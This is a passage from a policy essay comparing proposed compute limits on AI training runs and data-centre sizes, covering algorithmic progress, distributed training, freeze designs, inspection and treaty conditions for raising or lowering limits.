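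Algorithmic progress also seems to be slower in small training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. If most of the progress depends on scale in this way, a cap that keeps runs small would also reduce the benefit of new algorithms. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger than any tested.

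*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea mathematically. In the model, better algorithms raise capabilities only while developers have enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. However, the paper adds that researchers who faced a long-term limit might concentrate on algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty would give thousands of capable people a reason to look for such algorithms.

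The speed of algorithmic progress could also change. Scher and Thiergart point out that improving algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. They conclude that governments must either monitor more and more computing over time or monitor a large share of it from the start.

If progress is as fast as Epoch AI thinks, Miotti's yearly review would be too slow, because a threshold that was right at one conference would be ten times too high by the next. Governments could partly correct for this by setting each limit at the level they expect to be right at the end of the coming year.

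### Training across linked sites

The derivation assumes the whole run takes place at one site. If a developer could link ten sites of 3,250 H100s each without losing efficiency, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in nine days, or 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Distance used to make this difficult because the chips in a training run exchange so much data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind experiments (Douillard et al., 2025) that achieved comparable performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth earlier methods needed. If a connection previously had to carry 1,000 gigabits per second, 10 would now be enough, which is below the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats separate servers as one cluster. The draft also covers chips that work together over slower links.

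Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that restrictions on the connections between chips may quickly lose their effect, and recommend them only in combination with measures that track total computation. Given the DeepMind result, a regulator can no longer assume that slow connections would prevent a secret frontier-scale run across dozens of sites, although the result does not prove that such a run would succeed.

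One response is to divide the limit by the number of sites that a violator might link. Assuming a 30% loss of efficiency, the limit for a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall from 3,250 H100s to about 460 with ten sites and 46 with a hundred. There is no obvious number of sites to assume, since it depends on how many buildings a violator can afford and hide.

Another approach is to count all the computation used to produce a model, wherever it took place. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a design in which a secure processor attached to each chip issues a receipt for the chip's work and sends it along with the results. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. This would also catch a developer who split a large run into many small tasks, each below the cap. The hardware doesn't exist yet, and they expect it to require several years of research. Until then, governments would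 have to rely on inspectors to connect one site's work with another's.

### Reinforcement learning and finished models

Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after its initial training on text. Epoch AI estimates that the first models trained to reason in this way improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with roughly ten times more compute. On such tasks, a model trained this way with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match one trained without it on 10^26. To offset this, a regulator would have to cut the site limit from 3,250 H100s to 325.

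A clearly defined training cap can include reinforcement learning. Keep the Future Human adds any later training to the total for the original model, and the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for it. Reinforcement learning is difficult to restrict with a site limit, or with the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold, because someone can download a finished model and improve it with far fewer chips. Separate sites can also share the work relatively easily, because a model's attempts at different tasks do not depend on each other.

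Capabilities can grow after training too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation while it works on a problem. In a forum comment, Tan raises this as an objection to PauseAI's approach, which seems to assume that stopping larger training runs will stop more advanced AI.

The objection is stronger against a training cap than against a site limit. A training cap doesn't restrict how much hardware a company uses to run a legal model, while a site limit restricts the hardware whatever it is used for. But even a small site can run many copies. GPT-4 needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce text at human pace, by the earlier estimate, so 3,250 H100s at full speed could write as much text as 800,000 people. The company could also run more copies at other sites without connecting them, so a site limit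 restricts how much computation can go into one problem but not how much AI labour a company has in total.

### The case for keeping compute as a proxy

Despite these problems, compute explains much of the progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. It concluded that frontier progress could slow significantly if developers had to rely more on better algorithms.

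Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 15-fold a year. With compute frozen, developers would need about two and a half years to achieve the same gain through algorithms alone. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, matching one year's combined gain would take 1.7 years. A cap would therefore slow progress by a factor of roughly two without stopping it. The slowdown would be greater if new algorithms work less well in small runs.

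Some evidence suggests that the delay would be shorter. Epoch AI observes in its review of algorithmic progress that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability. If a limit of 3,250 H100s suited the least efficient developer, the limit for the most efficient one would have to be 53 H100s.

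A cap might also slow the discovery of new algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Some other innovations that depend on compute brought little benefit in small experiments or made the results worse. Researchers who could not run large experiments would have more trouble recognising such advances, though they could still find improvements that work at any scale.

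The main practical advantage of compute is that inspectors can check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing laws for relying on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent way to verify it. A limit on sites partly solves this problem, because inspectors can count the chips in a building and calculate the most computation they could have done in a given time, even if the owner keeps no records or falsifies them.

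*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a broader case for regulating AI through compute but predicts that this approach will become less effective. It recommends regulating only specialised AI chips, and accepts that hardware outside these rules will eventually be enough to produce many risky capabilities. On this view, compute limits are temporary, and governments need to develop other safeguards while the limits still work.

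Both treaty proposals allow for one such safeguard, testing capabilities directly. PauseAI's proposed pause applies to any model likely to exceed GPT-4, however little compute it takes, and Miotti's treaty lets governments add rules based on benchmark results or specific dangerous abilities. These tests can identify an efficient model that a compute cap misses, but they come too late to help set a site's size limit.

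## The proposals on one scale and the reasons behind them

The published limits are in chips, operations per second, megawatts or total training compute, and the table gives all of them in H100-equivalents. An asterisk marks a figure converted by arithmetic, and the others come from the proposals. The last two columns are all calculated, assuming 16-bit precision and 1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. For the megawatt measures, the table subtracts cooling and other overhead and uses the ratio at Abilene. Miotti's and PauseAI's treaties limit only training, so their rows give the smallest site that could reach the limit in 90 days. The share is each figure divided by the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

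| Proposal | Date | Published figure | Kind of limit | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Share of largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | 8 H100s | Limit on unmonitored chips | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0005% |
| *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* | 2023 | 10^16 FLOP/s | Ceiling on one running system | 10* | 0.01 | 0.0007% |
| MIRI draft | 2025 | 16 H100s | Reporting and monitoring | 16 | 0.016 | 0.001% |
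| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | 10^17 FLOP/s | Licensing | 100* | 0.1 | 0.007% |
| Miotti's treaty | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on training | 325* | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting for models, licensing for clusters | 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% |
| PauseAI's treaty | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Ceiling on training | 3,250* | 3 | 0.2% |
| Baker and colleagues, lower option | 2025 | Thousands of chips | Inspection | Thousands | 1–10 | 0.07–0.7% |
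| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | 10^19 FLOP/s | Ceiling on sites | 10,000* | 10 | 0.7% |
| Scher and Thiergart | 2024 | 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100s | Inspection (undecided) | 1,000–100,000 | 1–100 | 0.07–7% |
| S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | 2026 | 20 MW | Ban on building | 21,000* | 17 | 1.4% |
| Maine LD 307 and New York S.9144 | 2026 | 20 MW | Temporary ban on new sites | 21,000* | 17 | 1.4% |
| S. 5054 | 2026 | 25 MW | Disclosure | 26,000* | 21 | 1.8% |
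| Texas pause | 2026 | 75 MW | No grid approvals | 77,000* | 63 | 5% |
| Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | 10^20 operations/s | Reporting | 100,000* | 100 | 7% |
| Commerce proposal | 2024 | 10^20 operations/s | Reporting | 100,000* | 100 | 7% |
| SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^20 operations/s | Customer checks | 100,000* | 100 | 7% |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Ceiling on one running system | 100,000* | 100 | 7% |
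| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Example of a ceiling on clusters | 100,000* | 100 | 7% |
| Pay Your Own Way Act | 2026 | 100 MW | Full payment for electricity supply | 103,000* | 83 | 7% |
| Baker and colleagues, upper option | 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Inspection | Hundreds of thousands | 100–1,000 | 7–70% |

The shares will soon be out of date. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027, which would reduce every share by about a fifth.

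### Comparing like with like

Many of these numbers are far apart because they serve different purposes. A single treaty could contain both MIRI's reporting threshold of 16 H100s and Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments would declare every cluster above 16 chips and let inspectors visit it, but the size rules would prohibit only an AI system running at the speed of 100,000 H100s.

The limits on what an owner may build differ by a factor of about eight, a narrower range than the whole table suggests. They run from 10,000 H100-equivalents in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* to about 77,000 in Texas, with the 20 MW bills in between. They are close partly by coincidence, since ControlAI's limit is meant to prevent human extinction, while the 20 MW figure probably comes from the electricity industry.

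Reporting thresholds differ much more, from 16 H100s to about 100,000. Biden wanted to know about the largest American clusters, and a high threshold was enough for that. MIRI wants to stop anyone from secretly performing 10^24 FLOP, and Biden's threshold is too high for that because a few hundred chips can do it in three months.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on verification methods and don't specify a threshold. This is reasonable for research on cameras or power meters, but a government can't estimate the cost of an inspection system until it knows how many sites the system has to cover.

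### Freezing at the frontier

A limit set at the size of today's largest models wouldn't require anyone to know which AI systems are dangerous. Those models have not caused a catastrophe, so governments could forbid anything larger and leave existing owners alone.

Aguirre's 2023 essay and PauseAI's treaty both give this reason. Both limit training to 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took, a number that roughly follows from that reason. S. 4214 would also freeze the frontier, by stopping construction at every AI site, but its 20 MW threshold is unrelated to the size of the largest sites. None of the proposals sets its ceiling on facilities at the level of today's frontier, about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the highest ceiling in the table is 7% of that.

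The largest AI sites can grow severalfold while governments negotiate a limit. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Less than two years later, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000, about eleven times as many, and it grew by another third between August and November 2026. Governments needed a similar period, two years, to get from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed them to research, to the binding limits of the Montreal Protocol.

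If the treaty sets the baseline on the day of signing, companies will hurry to finish their buildings before then. Governments could instead choose an earlier date, such as the day the talks begin. But sites that grew after that date would have to shrink, and the treaty would lose the main attraction of a freeze.

Outsiders also can't measure the frontier precisely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the organisation cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. Epoch AI made the cut because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW. A freeze set in megawatts would therefore be easier to check than one set in H100-equivalents, but it would let owners keep installing more efficient chips.

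A freeze can also take two forms, with very different effects. One is a common ceiling at the size of the largest site, Colossus 2. It would stop at least five expansions that Epoch AI expects by 2028, including a Microsoft site in Wisconsin planned at 2,263 MW, but it would let smaller sites grow to that size. If all 99 sites in Epoch AI's overview reached the ceiling, their combined power capacity would be nearly eight times what it is today.

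The other form fixes every site at its current size, as S. 4214 does in the United States. An international agreement of this kind would lock in the American lead, so the Chinese government would have little reason to sign it. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Frozen models and growing hardware

If governments freeze AI models but let companies keep adding chips, the freeze becomes harder to defend each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, and takes 12 months to catch up.

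Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. After a two-year pause, a follower that started cheating would therefore need only 5.7 months to close the same gap, so the leader would have less than half the original time to notice and respond.

The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, which is true for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If each country also commits to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

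These dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains and risks, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it applies to any plan that caps training but lets hardware grow, including PauseAI's and Aguirre's. A ceiling on the size of each site would not stop that growth, because companies could build more sites. Halting construction in both countries would stop it, and so would strictly limiting chip production.

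Gan's model is also an argument against a common ceiling at the frontier. In the model, a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A common ceiling would allow China to match the leader's capacity, while fixing each site at its present size would give China a reason to stay out of an agreement.

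### A margin below the frontier

A limit below the frontier leaves a margin in case judgments about what is dangerous are wrong or algorithms improve. The MIRI draft would limit training runs to 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Miotti's 2023 limit was 1/20 of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the site ceiling in *A Narrow Path* was about 1/10 of the capacity of the largest site when the plan came out.

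Only MIRI gives enough of its reasoning for readers to test the size of its margin, and the algorithmic progress it expects accounts for only a small part of that margin. Miotti's treaty mentions algorithmic progress but does not use it to calculate 10^24, and *A Narrow Path* does not derive its ceiling from any stated margin.

A margin is easier to judge by how long it would last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years and MIRI's 500-fold margin lasts 5.7 years. If it falls by nine-tenths each year, the two margins last one year and 2.7 years. MIRI's draft would also ban much of the research behind this progress, so its margin should last longer if the ban works.

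A fixed limit becomes harder to comply with the longer governments delay adopting it. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* has not changed since 2024, but the largest site has grown nearly fifteenfold. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's overview now average 159 MW of IT power, while the ceiling corresponds to about 10 MW. To comply, their owners would need to spread the same equipment across roughly 1,600 buildings.

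Existing sites therefore have to shrink or accept controls. The MIRI draft relies on controls, which preserve more of what companies have already built but require more trust in inspectors. The pods that Scher and Thiergart suggest, with only slow links between them, are a compromise. Colossus 2 could stay in its building but would have to be split into about 150 pods to keep each within a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody reconnected the pods, but this is still much easier than moving the chips to 150 different places.

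### Working back from a dangerous run

A limit derived from the size of a dangerous training run is the most clearly connected to risk. Critics can dispute each assumption in the derivation, from the size of the run to how long a violator would be willing to wait, and new evidence about any of them changes the limit in a predictable way.

Of the proposals in the table, only MIRI's gives the arithmetic behind its site threshold of 16 chips, which would need about two years to reach its training limit. The training thresholds in Executive Order 14110, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are also round multiples of their speed thresholds, but that may be a coincidence.

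The weak point in deriving a site limit from a training limit is the choice of run size. Published prohibitions on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the site limits derived from them also vary by a factor of a thousand.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains why settling on a number is so hard. Training compute corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps". A regulator can target a level of performance by choosing a compute threshold, but a leap could put a dangerous model below it. The article discusses thresholds that decide which models need reports and evaluations, and setting one of those wrongly does less damage than setting a ceiling wrongly.

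Anyone who derives a ceiling this way should therefore publish the size of the training run they assumed along with the limit. Governments could then recalculate the limit if the assumption changed, which they could not do from "10,000 chips" alone. For example, if they later learned that runs of 10^25 FLOP were safe and runs of 10^26 were not, they could multiply the site limit by ten.

### Inspectors and small owners

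Detectability and the burden on small owners are reasons for choosing a reporting threshold, but neither establishes how much computing is dangerous. The threshold has to be high enough to spare small owners. If it is lower than the smallest facility inspectors can find, they have to rely on owners to come forward for the facilities in between.

MIRI uses both reasons, but they justify its threshold of 16 chips only in combination with the limit on training. On their own, they explain why the threshold isn't four chips, but they would support 100 at least as well as 16.

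The staged alternative in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts with the largest sites and is tied more closely to how easily sites can be detected. Its second step, 10,000 H100-equivalents, matches the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to become unreliable. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is also 10,000, but nothing in the plan's list of measures suggests that its drafters chose it for that reason.

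Baker and colleagues give two options for the limit, thousands of chips or hundreds of thousands. They base the lower option partly on the limits of inspection and the higher one on the size of frontier developers in 2025. At today's sizes, the reasoning behind the higher option would give a million chips or more, so that limit, like a freeze, depends on when it is set.

The number of owners affected is uncertain even at moderate thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 1 MW, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Most probably contain few AI chips. A government considering Aguirre's lower threshold would need a much better count to decide whether licensing was practical.

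### What a limit is for, and when to lift it

Many of the proposals describe their restrictions in much more detail than the conditions for lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines those conditions for an imagined agreement between China and NATO members to cap training compute. He assumes that some countries don't join and that members can't remotely switch off each other's chips.

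Finke points out that a government may want to leave because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or may want to leave even though it hasn't. He looked at treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty ends. Their exit rules mostly cover how an unhappy member may withdraw.

He compares possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each government, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. The table leaves out precedent and adds proposals that use each condition.

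| Condition for raising or ending a limit | Example | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | United Nations Charter | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed end date | Maine LD 307 | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | MIRI draft | Medium | High | Low |
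| Progress in safety and preparedness | MIRI draft, PauseAI's treaty | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that governments write later | Finke's recommendation | Not rated | Not rated | High |

The MIRI draft combines several of these. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring. They leave the details open, so governments that accept all the conditions could still disagree about whether they have been met.

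Finke rates progress in safety as moderately verifiable, which seems generous. One of his examples is a safeguard meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers attacked it for about 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty's limit had depended on the first result, it would have been raised too early.

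Aguirre would avoid this kind of error by raising his limits only if there are provable safety guarantees. But Finke notes that many people in AI development treat provably safe systems as unattainable. Aguirre's limits may therefore be permanent in practice, and governments should know that when they sign.

An end date is easy to verify but isn't tied to safety. Finke warns that companies which expected an agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing for a burst of development, and that lobbyists would organise around the date. He still recommends a five-year agreement, because nobody can yet write good conditions. A new organisation would use those years to propose conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

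This default is risky. If governments failed to agree because the danger was still unclear, the restrictions would lapse unless those governments agreed to extend them. Keeping the limit until governments voted to change it would be safer, but fewer of them might sign.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a run at the limit, it would still need a data centre, so a member that gave notice when construction began could respond by the time the site opened.

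A four-month notice period works if the limit is near the size of frontier sites, as Finke assumes. But a rival could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a 90-day run with only 325 H100s, which it could probably install in an existing building within weeks. Under that limit, four months would be too long for Finke's purpose. A lower limit needs a shorter notice period, or a reliable way to keep chips from countries that haven't signed.

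All of Finke's conditions concern raising or ending the limit, but a fixed limit also weakens over time even if nobody changes it. He acknowledges that progress would continue under a cap on compute. If that progress cut the compute needed to train a given model to a third each year, then after five years a developer under the same cap could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. An agreement based on compute therefore also needs conditions for lowering the cap, and these are more urgent than conditions for raising or ending it.

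The reasons for changing a limit should depend on its purpose. Evidence that a certain training run is safe should lead governments to raise a limit they derived from that run, but not one they chose to protect the electricity grid. S. 4214 combines several purposes. Congress would have to deal with jobs, electricity bills and the future of humanity before the ban ended, so a company that completely solved the electricity problem could still be barred from building.

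Finke suggests that governments might eventually restrict specific abilities of AI systems instead, such as copying themselves without human help. Such a rule would address the danger directly, so it would not need conditions for lifting it. But nobody has yet defined these abilities well enough to stop developers from evading the definition, and he thinks compute limits are more promising for now.

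### Who may change the number

| Proposal | Who decides | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Regular updates, no fixed dates |
| SB 1047 | State agency for the model threshold, legislature for the cluster threshold | Yearly from 2027 for models, no schedule for clusters |
| Miotti's treaty | Conference of governments | At least once a year |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Expert panel | After tests show more efficient training |
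| Keep the Future Human | International agency and its member states | No timetable |
| MIRI draft, normal procedure | Technical agency proposes, United States or China may veto | No fixed interval |
| MIRI draft, emergency | Director-General | At once, for 30 days |
| S. 4214 | Congress | Whenever it passes a new law |
| Finke's agreement | Governments, on a new organisation's proposal | Within five years, or seven with an extension |

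If progress is threefold a year, a fixed limit loosens by about 10% a month, and if it is tenfold, by about 21%. A conference that met once a year could keep up with the slower rate if it set each limit with a threefold margin, but Congress probably could not keep up with either rate.

The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would tie its decisions most closely to evidence, but it would always act after the event. The MIRI draft's Director-General could act on a warning before anyone used a more efficient training method. This is the fastest power in any of the proposals, and it would let one official make decisions worth billions of dollars. The 30-day limit is a sensible restraint, at least for changes to the training limits.

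None of these procedures makes it clearly easier to lower a limit than to raise it. Yet a limit that is too high could permit something governments can't undo, while one that is too low wastes money until they correct it. In the MIRI draft's normal procedure, the same veto can block either an increase or a reduction. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time, so a government that wanted weaker restrictions could get them by vetoing every reduction.

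Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before its reporting rule was final, which shows how quickly a limit can disappear. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but the United States has withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement.

If governments lowered site limits frequently, a company that built a legal site with 9,000 H100s could find it above the limit a year later, and rebuilding a data centre is harder than cancelling a training run. Governments could adjust training limits every few months and site limits less often, with enough margin in the site limits to last until the next review.
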